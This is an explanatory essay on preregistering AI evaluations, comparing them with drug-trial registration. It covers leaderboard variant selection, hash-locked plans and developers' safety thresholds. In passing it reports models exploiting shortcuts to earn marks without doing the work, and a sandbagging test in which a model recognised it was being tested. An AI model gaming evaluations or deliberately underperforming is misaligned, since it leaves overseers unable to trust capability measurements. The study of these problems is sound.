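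The *scaffold* is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on simulated hacking when the scaffold preserved the relevant parts of a long session. The choice of tools also affects the score. AISI, for example, kept internet access off. A model with a web browser may look up the answer instead of working it out, and a model without one may fail a task that any real attacker could do.

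The evaluator also has to limit how long the model may work, usually with a budget of *tokens*, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. OpenAI describes an earlier AISI test in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest budget, so the score depended partly on the limit AISI chose.

### Running and scoring it

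Models give different answers on different attempts, so the result can depend on how many attempts the evaluator makes. AISI reported that in an earlier test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack called The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. If its chance of success was 30% each time, an evaluator who made one attempt would have had a 70% chance of reporting failure, while one who made ten would have had a 97% chance of seeing at least one success.

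An evaluator can also decide when to stop testing as the results come in. Stopping once the score looks good biases the score, as it would in a drug trial. It is much safer to stop once the score is precise enough, and AISI has released a tool that does this.

Evaluators then have to get the answers marked. For open-ended tasks they often use a second AI model, whose verdict can depend on its version and on the order of the answers. They must also decide what counts as a genuine success, because models sometimes find a shortcut that earns the marks without doing the work. The evaluator METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a skilled person about 13 hours. OpenAI reports that the estimate fell to about 6 hours when METR stopped counting successes that came from such shortcuts. Both estimates came from the same runs. AISI found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations,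 so evaluators will have to make this decision often.

A model may also refuse a task. The evaluator can count the refusal as a failure, leave the task out, ask again, or switch the safeguards off, as AISI did. If the evaluator wants to know what the model could do for a criminal who got round its safeguards, counting refusals as failures can make the model look less capable than it is, because it may refuse tasks it could do.

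An evaluator can choose how to count runs cut short by equipment faults. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that one of GPT-6 Astra's 12 runs on Zero Energy ended early because of an unrelated fault. AISI reported success in all 11 completed runs. Counting the lost run as a failure would lower the success rate from 100% to 92%, which makes little difference here but might in a closer case.

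AISI also disclosed a more serious mistake in the set-up, which gave the models more access to the company's internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They still had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold. The result is therefore better evidence that the models can move through a network than that they can break into one from outside. Thesis9 reports that AISI will test the two starting points separately in the next version.

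Because AISI disclosed the error, readers can allow for it. Quietly fixing it and rerunning the test would also have been defensible, which is why errors are a problem for evaluators with a stake in the result. If they fix and rerun only when an error has moved the score in an unwelcome direction, their results will be biased even if every fix is correct.

### Turning scores into a verdict

Many evaluators compare the model with people. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a human about 20 hours, but a different estimate would make the same performance look more or less impressive. When evaluators time real people, choosing slow or inexperienced testers makes the model look better.

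The evaluator then picks a *metric*, the figure that summarises the runs. Mythos Preview's ten attempts at The Last Ones support at least three true summaries: the model solved the test, it succeeded 30% of the time, or it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps (69%). *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, gives an average success rate of 59% for one group of hacking tests, but for another it reports that the model solved 20 of 22 challenges at least once. These metrics measure different things, and there may be good reasons to use both. For example, "at least once" suits an attacker who can keep trying. But a reader can't tell from the figures whether the evaluator chose the metrics before or after seeing the results.

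After that, somebody must decide whether the result crosses a threshold. A developer that writes its own threshold can revise it, and a threshold defined in words leaves room for argument. One of OpenAI's criteria for its highest cyber rating, "Critical", is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy had automated defences but no security staff watching for intruders, so someone could have argued that it wasn't hardened enough to count. AISI concluded that its results supported the rating, which OpenAI had already given the model.

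Finally, the developer decides which evaluations to publish at all.

Most of these choices have a counterpart in a drug trial:

| Choice in an AI evaluation | Counterpart in a drug trial |
|---|---|
| Model version | Formulation of the drug |
| Prompt | Instructions to patients and raters |
| Scaffold | None |
| Tools | Other treatments that patients may use |
| Token budget | Dose and length of treatment |
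| Number of attempts | Sample size, but none for taking the best of several attempts |
| Scoring model | The clinician who rates the patients |
| Refusals and crashes | Patients who don't take the drug or who drop out |
| Human baseline | Comparison group |
| Metric | Method of aggregation |
| Threshold | Smallest benefit that matters to patients |
| Which tests to report | Which outcomes and trials to publish |

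An AI evaluator can easily run a model ten times from the same starting point and keep the best result, or build new software around the model to find out how well it could perform. Both choices can change a score a great deal, but neither arises in a drug trial, so a list of registry fields copied from medicine would miss them. Gringras and Salahshoor cite 2024 work by METR which found that, on some tasks, better elicitation (the effort to bring out what a model can do) made a much bigger difference than a newer model.

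### One question, 2,430 experiments

Vaccaro's catalogue of these choices is the most detailed, and covers experiments that use AI agents as participants the way psychologists use people. It lists 31 choices in seven groups, from selecting the model to reporting the results. Some are easy to overlook, such as whether the model keeps its memory between trials, how many requests the researcher sends at once, and which worked examples the prompt includes.

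To show how much the choices can matter, Vaccaro tested language models for *anchoring*, the tendency of people to let an irrelevant number influence their estimates. For example, people tend to guess that a river is longer if someone first asks them whether it is longer than 5,000 miles. She combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, which makes 2,430 defensible versions of the experiment.

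She scored each version on an index where zero means the anchor had no effect. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The 2,430 results ranged from strongly negative, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.0. A researcher could appear to have done a careful check by reporting on three models from different companies, whether they picked three that all showed human-like anchoring or three that showed none.

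The range somewhat exaggerates the problem. The nine models may differ in how prone they are to anchoring, in which case part of the spread reflects those differences rather than arbitrary choices. Even if none of the choices mattered, noise would put the highest and lowest of 2,430 estimates far apart. Vaccaro presents the simulation as an illustration and makes no claim about whether language models anchor. The simulation does show that a single reported version of such an experiment is weak evidence unless readers know how the researcher chose it.

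She considers ordinary benchmarks less exposed because their fixed questions and standard metrics leave evaluators fewer choices to change after seeing the scores. Danger tests like Zero Energy seem closer to her experiments, since evaluators often build both the tasks and the scaffold.

Publishing the code lets anyone rerun the experiment, and some computer scientists think this solves the problem. Vaccaro replies that others can then repeat the version the researcher kept, but the code doesn't show which versions the researcher tried and dropped. Someone could search for the dropped versions, but reviewers have little time and few other researchers would pay to do it.

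### Twenty-seven private variants

The best-documented case of developers choosing among results involves Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models. A user enters a request, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. The site uses millions of these votes to score each model by the Bradley-Terry method, which estimates each competitor's strength from who beat whom.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the operators let some developers enter many variants under false names and publish the score of only one. The researchers counted 27 private variants that Meta entered between January and March 2025, all just before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 that Google entered in the same period. Meta had another 16 on a separate ranking for models that handle images. The researchers found no private variants from academic laboratories,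 and think only certain developers knew this was allowed.

Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if the variants are identical. Each score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so some are too high by luck, and the highest is likely to be one of those. Singh and colleagues tested this by secretly entering the same model twice. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four models from other companies or laboratories ranked between them.

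Each score has a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance alone can explain the 17-point gap. With that margin, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points above its true strength. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them, though part of that gap may reflect a real difference in strength.

Singh and colleagues also simulated the advantage, but they report the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Several of them work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the ranking. They disclose that they began the study after noticing that the site showed a Cohere model to users less often than its rivals.

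LMArena's operators disputed the findings. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, they defended the ranking's integrity and said they show the best models more often to give users a better experience. According to the news site The Decoder, they also denied that entering more variants automatically helps, and said they try to meet every developer's request for testing. In their first reply, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, they said "we only publish the score for the model they release publicly".

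Willison objects that this misses the main point, because a developer can see all the scores before deciding which model to release. He is right, but how much doing so distorts the ranking depends on which votes count. If the published score uses only votes cast after release, the part of the winner's score that came from luck will disappear. The developer still gains from picking the variant that voters like best, but that gain reflects a real preference. If the score includes votes from the private test, the luck remains. Either way, readers don't learn about the 26 variants that lost.

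Singh and colleagues recommend that the site permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit each developer to testing perhaps three variants at a time. Like a drug trial registry, the full set of scores would show readers how many attempts lay behind the winner.

### Missing an alarm at 45%

The same kind of selection can hide a risk when the test measures a dangerous capability. Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards if its model scores 45% or more on a hacking test. The model's true score, averaged over all reasonable set-ups, is 50%, so the developer should strengthen its safeguards. But scores vary between set-ups and are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 4 points.

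The alarm is 5 points below the true score, or 1.25 standard deviations. A single set-up scores below the alarm about 11% of the time. If the developer tries ten independent set-ups, the chance that at least one scores below it is 1 − 0.894^10, or about 67%. Real set-ups share the same model and many of the same tasks, so their scores tend to move together. The right-hand column uses an assumed correlation of 0.5 between every pair.

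| Set-ups tried | Chance that at least one misses the alarm, independent | Same, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 11% |
| 3 | 28% | 23% |
| 10 | 67% | 42% |
| 20 | 89% | 53% |

Correlation between the set-ups' scores reduces the risk, but a developer that may choose among ten set-ups still has a 42% chance of finding one that gives a favorable result. This can happen without dishonesty. An engineer might suspect a bug after seeing a score of 52%, try another set-up, and accept its score of 44% without looking for a bug there too.

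A company can select either high or low scores for the same model. With ten independent set-ups, the highest score would average about 56% and the lowest about 44%. The company could report the highest in its launch announcement and the lowest in its safety report, and both would be real results from reasonable tests.

Fixing one set-up in advance brings the chance of a missed alarm back to 11%, but no lower. Reporting the scores from all ten set-ups would be better, since their average would probably be close to 50%. For a danger test, there is also a case for judging the model by its highest credible score, because an attacker will use whichever set-up works best. But by the same arithmetic, a model with a true score of 40% would then set off a false alarm 67% of the time. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad a missed alarm would be.

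### Where the comparison with drug trials breaks down

An AI evaluation may take only an afternoon to repeat, whereas a drug trial takes years and new patients. Even Zero Energy, an unusually demanding test, took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168 per run with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Constantin. Repeating all 12 runs would cost roughly $2,000. Building the network took AISI five months, but once a test exists, money hardly limits how often a developer can repeat it.

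The economist John Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, conclude that registering such cheap experiments has little benefit. They argue that registration works for ordinary experiments because those are expensive to repeat. Vaccaro concludes instead that cheap reruns make a commitment more necessary, because they make it easier to search for a welcome result. Her argument seems stronger where the evaluator has a stake in the answer. Cheap reruns protect readers if outsiders can do them too, but outsiders usually can't get an unreleased model, or one with its safeguards off.

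Discarded evaluation runs also leave little public trace. Many people know that a clinical trial took place because it involves hospitals, an ethics committee and hundreds of patients. A developer may log every evaluation run, but readers see only the runs it reports.

Trial registration depends on a clear start date. Journals can check whether a sponsor registered before the first patient enrolled because hospitals record the enrollment date. AI evaluations have no comparable start date, since developers test models repeatedly during training and evaluators need practice runs to check that the scaffold works. A researcher could try fifteen prompts, choose one, register it that evening and truthfully state that the official test had not begun. Vaccaro's proposed registration template therefore includes a question about earlier practice runs, but readers would have to trust the answer.

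Drug trials and tests for dangerous AI differ most in what the sponsor hopes to find. A drug company usually wants its trial to show an effect, and a badly run trial, with too few patients or too low a dose, will probably miss the effect and lose the company money. Self-interest therefore pushes the company to test the drug's benefits properly. The sponsor of an AI danger test may want a low score, and a weak test produces one. The closest parallel in medicine is the search for side effects, where a small or short trial may find few.

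A developer can get a low score without switching anything. In the example above, suppose it plans from the start to leave out a useful tool, which lowers the expected score from 50% to 42%. Its single planned test will then fail to trigger the alarm 77% of the time. If it published the plan in advance, followed it exactly and reported every result, an audit would find no discrepancy. A drug sponsor can similarly bias a trial through its design by choosing a weak competitor for its drug.

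OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation "a measurement failure" and wants evaluators to describe a score as a lower bound if it is still rising with the budget. It also asks them to run at least one test of its models with Codex, its own coding software. That should help bring out what the models can do, but it means the developer supplies part of the test.

AISI similarly describes its Zero Energy findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". It notes that GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt, might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. A developer could have taken the same failures as proof that the model was safe.

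Weak elicitation can be unintentional. Gringras and Salahshoor found that the typical academic paper tested a model that trailed the best one available at the time by about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. They had to estimate the testing date for most papers, and the gap was only a third as large in the papers that reported it. Most of these researchers presumably had no stake in a low score. Better models cost more, and access to them can be hard to get.

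Developers sometimes want high scores, which impress customers and don't always prevent a release. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra its own most serious cyber rating and still released it, with tighter safeguards. Readers therefore have to work out which result would have suited the developer in each case, while in a drug trial this is usually obvious.

Unlike a drug, a model may also lower its own score, which evaluators call *sandbagging*. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for this by letting the model learn that a high score might lead its developers to remove some of its abilities or block its release. OpenAI reports that the model still answered correctly, so the scores gave no sign of sandbagging. But in 52% of those samples, its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised a test of its alignment, compared with none in the versions without that threat. If the scores had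 been low, an evaluator would have needed to read the reasoning to tell whether the model couldn't do the tasks or had chosen not to.

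## Ways to commit an AI evaluation in advance

Evaluators can give up most of these choices by writing down how they will run and score a test before they see any results, and filing the plan where they can't quietly change it. AISI reports that members of an international network of government evaluators already agree they should specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run a test. But after stating that purpose, they can still choose the prompt, scaffold, budget and metric later.

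A stricter approach is to review proposals before researchers run their experiments, much as journals do with registered reports. Workshops at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, tried this in 2020 and 2021, but it did not become a normal route to publication. In 2026 Vaccaro was still urging conferences to consider separate tracks for preregistered studies. The approach may have failed to spread partly because a rival can publish first while a team waits for reviewers before running its experiment.

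### Forms to fill in

In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a general six-phase procedure for AI evaluations. Evaluators first state the purpose of the test and what would count as success. They then choose and justify a method and specify how they will analyse the data. In the third phase, they write a project plan and deposit everything so far in a time-stamped repository. They collect the data, analyse it and draw conclusions only after making this deposit. Finally, they file a report that explains any departures from the plan.

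Depositing a plan in advance commits evaluators to a list of tests and an analysis, so readers can see if a reported evaluation leaves out a test. Carro and colleagues complain that recent system cards give very little information about why the developer chose the benchmarks it reported, or whether it ran others.

The commitment is fairly loose, though. Practice runs come after the deposit, and evaluators may adjust the protocol if those runs reveal problems. They may also adjust the analysis after a first look at the data, when a sponsor would be most tempted to do so. They have to document each change, but as with trial registration, this works only if somebody compares the deposited version with the later one. The procedure also doesn't cover in detail how to use the results to decide whether to release a model. A developer could follow all six phases and still argue afterwards about whether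 a result of 44% is close enough to an alarm threshold of 45%.

Carro and colleagues worked through six examples, five of which applied the procedure retrospectively to existing studies. The examples show that evaluators can use the procedure, but give no evidence that it changes what they report.

Vaccaro's template for behavioural experiments on AI agents is much more detailed. Researchers give the exact version of the model, the settings that control randomness, the token budget and the limit on retries. They copy out every prompt word for word, because a paraphrase would leave room to change the prompt later. If a second model marks the answers, they also give its version and instructions. They state in advance how they will handle refusals and garbled answers, and which analyses test a hypothesis and which are exploratory.

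They must also report how many versions of the prompt they tried in practice runs, which models they used, and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. Readers can use this information much as they would use the number of outcomes in a drug trial. A result from the first prompt tried deserves more trust than the same result from the fifteenth. Vaccaro accepts that a dishonest researcher can lie about practice runs, but argues that a false statement in a dated record is riskier for the researcher than saying nothing, especially if the raw outputs are public.

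Her template allows for tests that have to adapt. Researchers can register a rule such as "if accuracy in the pilot is below 20%, lengthen the context by 500 tokens", and then follow it. They can also register a set of prompts and models, as long as they report every result and decide in advance how to combine the results.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 52 papers on how to evaluate AI and proposes a framework with two commitments. Before building the test, evaluators register what it will measure, what kinds of task it will include and how they will select them. The other two schemes can miss this stage, when someone with a model at hand can keep the tasks the model fails and drop the ones it passes. After building the test but before anyone runs it, evaluators register their hypotheses, thresholds and decision rules, along with checks that the scoring code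 works. They also record the score they expect, which makes it harder to claim later that a surprising result was unsurprising.

| | PREP-Eval | Vaccaro's template | Evaluation Cards framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| When evaluators register | After planning, before practice runs | After practice runs, before the main test | Before building the test, and again before running it |
| Practice runs | Any resulting changes documented | Number and purpose disclosed | Models and purpose reported |
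| Who can see the plan | The public or selected parties | The public | The public |
| Later changes | Explained in the final report | Disclosed and justified | Dated and justified |

However, the website that Reuel and colleagues built on this framework does not collect the commitments. They left plans and pilot runs to separate registries and limited the site to information likely to appear in published documents, because evaluators have rarely adopted forms that they must fill in by hand. Even the published information is usually incomplete. Across roughly 102,000 results, 96.5% of model, benchmark and metric combinations lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, and 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs had scores from only one party. An auditor who had an evaluation plan would therefore usually lack a complete record of the test to compare it with.

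It is also unclear whether experts want these commitments in a standard. Reuel and colleagues turned their framework into a list of items for a Delphi exercise, in which experts rate proposals over several rounds and see the group's responses. In one item, they propose a registered analysis plan and "externally verifiable pre-run readiness checks". The exercise was still under way when they published. It appears to be Evals-consensus, which AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes as drawing on people from government, universities, industry and evaluation practice.

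### Locking the file

An evaluator can easily edit a plan stored on their own computer. Edits become detectable with a *cryptographic hash*, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a file of any length into 64 characters. The same file always produces the same fingerprint, and changing a single comma produces a completely different one, so anyone who has the fingerprint can later check whether the file they are shown is the original.

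*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) used hashes to lock a test of whether models can work out unfamiliar laws of physics. In one imaginary world, a steady push gives an object a steady speed instead of making it accelerate. The model has to find the rules from twelve everyday observations, restate them precisely, make predictions from them, and review its own work.

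Zhang wrote a file for each of three such worlds before generating the data he would report. Each file contained his predictions, the exact prompts, the pass criteria and the scripts for judging answers. He put the file's hash in its header and labelled that version in git, a program that records successive versions of files. Software recomputed the hash at every later change and rejected any file that no longer matched. If he found a flaw in a criterion, he issued a new version, left the old one in place, and marked the affected results as a deviation.

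Three models each made five attempts at each of three worlds, and their combined passes were 6 of 15, 6 of 15 and 0 of 15. In the first, the world of steady pushes, GPT-5.5 found rules with the right content in all five attempts, but three failed because the rules were repetitive or badly organised. It passed 2 of 5, while Claude Opus 4.7 passed 3 of 5. Without the requirement for well-organised rules, GPT-5.5 would have passed all five and come first, and the combined total would have risen from 6 to 9. An evaluator who could set that criterion after seeing the answers could therefore choose which model came first.

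Zhang says the lock makes such drift "impossible rather than merely discouraged", which is too strong. Matching hashes show that two files are identical, but not when they were written. Git takes its dates from the author's computer, and whoever controls a repository can rewrite its history until other people hold copies. An author could also change both the plan and the hash in the header, in which case the automatic check would pass and only the history would show the change. To establish a date, the author has to give the hash to somebody else, for example by posting it on a public website that someone else runs.

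Even a reliably dated hash does not show what the evaluator did before creating it. An evaluator could run a test twenty times in private, pick the set-up that gave the best result, and then lock that set-up in a hashed file. The file would be authentic, and the official run would follow it exactly.

An evaluator could also lock several plans and reveal only one. The developer in the earlier example had ten set-ups and an alarm at 45%. If it sealed ten plans, ran them all, and opened only the one with the lowest score, it would have the same 42% chance of missing the alarm as a developer with no plan. Outsiders need to know how many plans exist, which a numbered public register could show but a hash can't.

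### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

Registration in medicine works because the patients' results do not exist when the sponsor writes the plan. But if an AI model is already on the market, anyone can get results in minutes, before writing a plan. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to address this problem for researchers who use language models to classify data.

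The researcher develops the procedure on current models, then registers it with criteria for which future models qualify. The criteria must be exact enough for an outsider to tell whether a new model meets them. The researcher runs the final analysis on the first qualifying model to come out. Nobody can have tuned the prompts to that model's answers, because the researcher registered them before its release.

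Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on questions with known answers. They gave models 100 reviews of scientific papers from 2020 and asked which were AI-written. Chatbots were not yet widely available, so the true share should be zero. They also gave the models 100 pairs of food diaries, each from one person on consecutive days, and asked which day the person ate fewer calories. Nothing had happened between the two days, so the second should be lower about half the time. A dishonest researcher would want to find AI-written reviews in the first task and evidence of a successful diet in the second.

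The study tested 11 configurations on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The configurations included leading instructions, worked examples, settings that made answers more random, and ten items in one prompt. A configuration counted as a successful manipulation if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day in at least 53% of the diaries.

Their main measure is the *mitigation rate*. Write H(m, c) = 1 if configuration c gives a false result on model m, and H(m, c) = 0 if it doesn't. Then

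mitigation rate = (number of cases where H(m, c) = 1 and H(next model, c) = 0) ÷ (number of cases where H(m, c) = 1 and there is a next model).

Of the successful manipulations, 73.9% for the reviews (17 of 23) and 72.7% for the diaries (32 of 44) would have failed if the researcher had been required to use the next model.

Thomas and colleagues followed their own advice and registered their plan on 25 March 2026, after testing 14 of the models. The first qualifying release, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Six of the seven configurations that had given false results on the previous model, GPT 5.4, failed on Grok 4.20. With only seven cases, the 95% confidence interval for that proportion is wide, from roughly 49% to 97%.

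That test also deviated slightly from its registration. According to a footnote, GPT 5.4 came out shortly before the registration and was not on the registered list of earlier models. Readers can check in the paper's full table of results that the deviation did no harm. Starting from GPT 5.3 Chat, the next newest model, gives five successful manipulations, all of which failed on Grok 4.20.

#### How much the waiting achieved

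The same table can be used to compare configurations that gave a false result with those that didn't, which the mitigation rate leaves out. A manipulation may fail on the next model because it doesn't transfer, or because its first success was a fluke. If it was a fluke, the configuration should be no more likely to give a false result on the next model than one that had given none.

| | Reviews | Diaries |
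|---|---|---|
| False result on the next model, after a false result | 6 of 23 (26%) | 12 of 44 (27%) |
| False result on the next model, after none | 16 of 163 (10%) | 31 of 129 (24%) |

For the diaries, the two rates are nearly the same, so most of these manipulations look like luck. The 53% bar was low. A model answering at random would reach it on 100 pairs about 31% of the time. Only two of the 44 false results reached 59%, the level Thomas and colleagues give for statistical significance. They chose the lower bar to catch small shifts in a small sample.

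For the reviews, a manipulation that had worked before was more than twice as likely to work as other configurations were. Some prompts seem to mislead models in general. When judging ten reviews at once, three consecutive tested releases gave false alarms, at rates of 3%, 3% and 13%.

The protocol looks useful because it takes away the researcher's freedom to search through configurations, and a researcher who can search nearly always finds something. Four of the six models released after the registration still had at least one configuration that gave a false result, so waiting for a better model without committing in advance would have offered little protection.

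The researcher can still choose strategically which configuration to register. Thomas and colleagues tested choosing the one with the most extreme result on the latest model and choosing the one that had worked most often so far, and at least 60% of the manipulations still failed. The protocol also did not seem to hide real effects. When they resampled the diaries to create a true difference, the next model detected it about as often as a second run of the same model did. The protocol adds a median delay of about ten days at the pace of model releases in their study.

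#### When the model is the thing being tested

In this research, the model is used to measure something else. The share of AI-written reviews from 2020 does not depend on which model does the counting, so if the next model gives a different result, at least one of the results is wrong. A safety test measures the model itself, so if a set-up developed on one model gives a higher score on the next, the second model may just be more capable, and the difference does not necessarily reveal an error.

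A developer could lock the design of a safety test before it finishes training the model to be tested. It could not then adjust the prompts, scaffold, metric or threshold to fit that model's scores. This would also establish a clear date before which nobody could have seen the result, which AI testing otherwise lacks.

But a developer has much better practice material than an outside researcher. It saves many versions from the same training run, and a set-up that gives a low score on last week's version will probably give one on the final version. When Thomas and colleagues looked at one company's models at a time, the mitigation rate was at least 50%, in some cases lower than the overall figure, although the numbers were small. Successive versions of a single model should resemble each other even more. To be as effective as the protocol, the lock would have to come before the developer had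 any version close to the final one.

A researcher who counts AI-written reviews has no influence over what xAI releases next, but a developer makes the model it tests. Locking a danger test early stops the developer from adapting the test to the model, but it can still train the model to suit the test. It might do this unintentionally, by adding training data that happens to resemble the tasks. An outside evaluator can limit this by keeping the tasks secret.

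A set-up locked too early may also work badly with the new model. Gemini 3 Pro Preview produced no usable results on either task under the fixed configurations, and Gemini 3.5 Flash produced none on the diaries. A researcher classifying data can discard such a model and wait for another, but a safety evaluator has to test the model that is about to be released. If the evaluator counts garbled answers as failed attempts, the model will look harmless.

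For danger tests, the plan should probably set a minimum effort at elicitation and leave evaluators free to do more. They would report the score from the locked set-up, then any higher score they reached by adapting it. Later changes could therefore raise the official result but never lower it. Vaccaro mentions a "worst-case summary" as one way to combine a registered set of variants, which would have a similar effect. This approach would produce more false alarms, since the highest of many scores is partly luck.

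### A registered danger test with human participants

An *uplift study* tests how dangerous an AI model is by measuring whether people do better at a harmful or sensitive task with the model's help. These studies are already similar enough to clinical trials that researchers can apply the same rules. Carro and colleagues say their protocol is less suited to uplift studies, which can draw on established methods from psychology and the social sciences.

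*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a preregistered trial. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with language models or with only the internet. The primary outcome was whether a participant completed the whole core series of laboratory tasks. In the language model group, 5.2% completed it, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference that chance easily explains (p = 0.76).

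The secondary results were a little less reassuring. The group with models succeeded more often on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was significant. The researchers later pooled the tasks and estimated that models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They labelled this analysis post hoc, meaning that they devised it after seeing the data.

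Without a registered primary outcome, a company that sells models could have stressed the 5.2% and the 6.6%, and a campaigner could have used the same data to stress the factor of 1.4. With registration, readers can see which figure the researchers had agreed to be judged by, and they can see from the labels that the other should be treated as a lead for further work.

Registering an outcome in advance doesn't make it sensitive. A sponsor that wanted a reassuring answer could register an outcome that almost nobody achieves and follow its plan exactly. So few people in either group of this trial finished the series that it would have found a significant difference only about 30% of the time, even if models had doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13%. The null result is therefore weak evidence that the models gave no help, and it concerns models from mid-2025, which newer ones have far surpassed.

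### Cost, speed, secrecy and surprises

Writing a detailed plan takes time, and Vaccaro concedes that researchers will sometimes have to report an analysis they have come to think is inferior. For a serious danger test, planning takes little time compared with the rest of the work. AISI took months to build its simulated company network, so a few more days on a plan would hardly have mattered. A detailed plan is harder to justify for a routine benchmark with fixed questions and a standard metric, because there is less to commit to. Carro and colleagues exclude such tests from their protocol.

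They also say it is poorly suited to evaluations on very short timelines. This limit is more serious, because outside evaluators may get only days with a model before its release. AISI's test of a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, ran from 10 to 13 November, according to Constantin. An evaluator can avoid most of the delay by writing the plan before the model arrives, with a blank for the model's name, and reusing the plan for the next model. A plan already used on several companies' models is also hard to change in favour of one of them. According to Carro and colleagues, AISI said in 2024 that preregistration speeds up its evaluations.

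Secrecy is a better objection. If evaluators publish their tasks in advance, the tasks may end up in training data, and the model may then pass by remembering the answers. Some tasks for testing dangerous knowledge are dangerous to publish at all. A sealed deposit deals with much of this. The evaluator publishes only the hash, which reveals nothing useful about a long document, and gives the full plan to a trusted third party. (A hash of a very short text is less safe. Anyone could compute the hashes of "the threshold is 1%", "the threshold is 2%" and so on until one matched, so the author should add a string of random characters.)

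An evaluator who seals a plan can decline to open it, just as the sponsor of Study 329 described an analysis plan and never produced it. It is safer if somebody else holds the plan and opens it on a fixed date whatever the result. Thomas and colleagues point out that existing registries already have rules of this kind. The Open Science Framework, a website where researchers deposit plans, makes them public when an embargo ends, and another site, AsPredicted, blocks submissions that nearly duplicate earlier ones. Both rules also make it harder to seal ten plans and open only one, though an evaluator who uses several sites could still try.

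The last objection is that nobody can plan for behaviour they have never seen. A model may find a shortcut through the test, or a fault may give it access that the evaluators didn't intend, as happened with AISI's network. Evaluators should then change the rules. They can do what medical researchers do and publish a dated amendment that gives the reason and states whether they had already seen scores. Usually they can also keep the complete record of each run and score it under both the old rule and the new one. Readers learn more from METR's two estimates for GPT-5.4, with and without shortcuts counted as successes, than they would from either alone.

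Evaluators also need to leave part of the test unplanned so that they can follow up anything odd, and to label what they find there as exploratory, as in registered reports. Vaccaro argues that this protects unexpected discoveries, because a surprise that researchers openly report as one and then confirm in a registered test is more believable than a finding they pretend to have predicted. In a danger test, the label should affect how confident people are in a finding but not determine what they do about it. A developer that finds signs of a dangerous ability during unplanned exploration has weaker evidence than a registered test would give, but may still have good reason to delay a release while somebody runs that test.

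## Developers' own thresholds and whether they were kept

A *frontier safety framework* is the nearest thing AI developers have to a registered threshold. It is a public document in which a company names a dangerous ability, describes how it will look for it, and promises a response if it finds it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

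Anthropic tests whether its models can do software jobs that take an engineer two to eight hours. For models that reach this level, it promised stronger security and tests for more advanced abilities. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the test is 45 hard programming tasks from a public benchmark, and the threshold is an average pass rate above 50% over ten attempts. An outsider who knows the metric, the score and the number of attempts could check the result almost as easily as they could compare a trial's article with a specific registry entry.

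Most of the thresholds that matter are much vaguer.

### What the current versions fix

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest version on 2 December. Two of its four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could sabotage their own developers, and one concerns AI that automates research.

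The research threshold is the most precisely worded. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. Twice the normal rate means two years' progress in one, so if better hardware and better algorithms each normally contribute a factor of 3 a year, annual progress would have to rise from 9-fold to 81-fold.

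This threshold is more specific than "dangerous research ability", but someone still has to estimate the normal rate and decide how much of the change is due to automation. Anthropic concedes in the policy that "we cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, which covers Google DeepMind's models, defines its levels in words too. A model reaches the critical level for hacking if it gives attackers enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Google runs what it calls early warning evaluations and sets an alert threshold that a model is meant to reach before the critical level. The framework contains no scores for these alerts, which may combine test results with expert opinion.

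Google may also move an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if staff judge that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This flexibility makes sense because a threshold meant to give early warning will sometimes be reached much too early. But trial registries exist to expose this kind of change, which outsiders can't notice if they never knew the original threshold.

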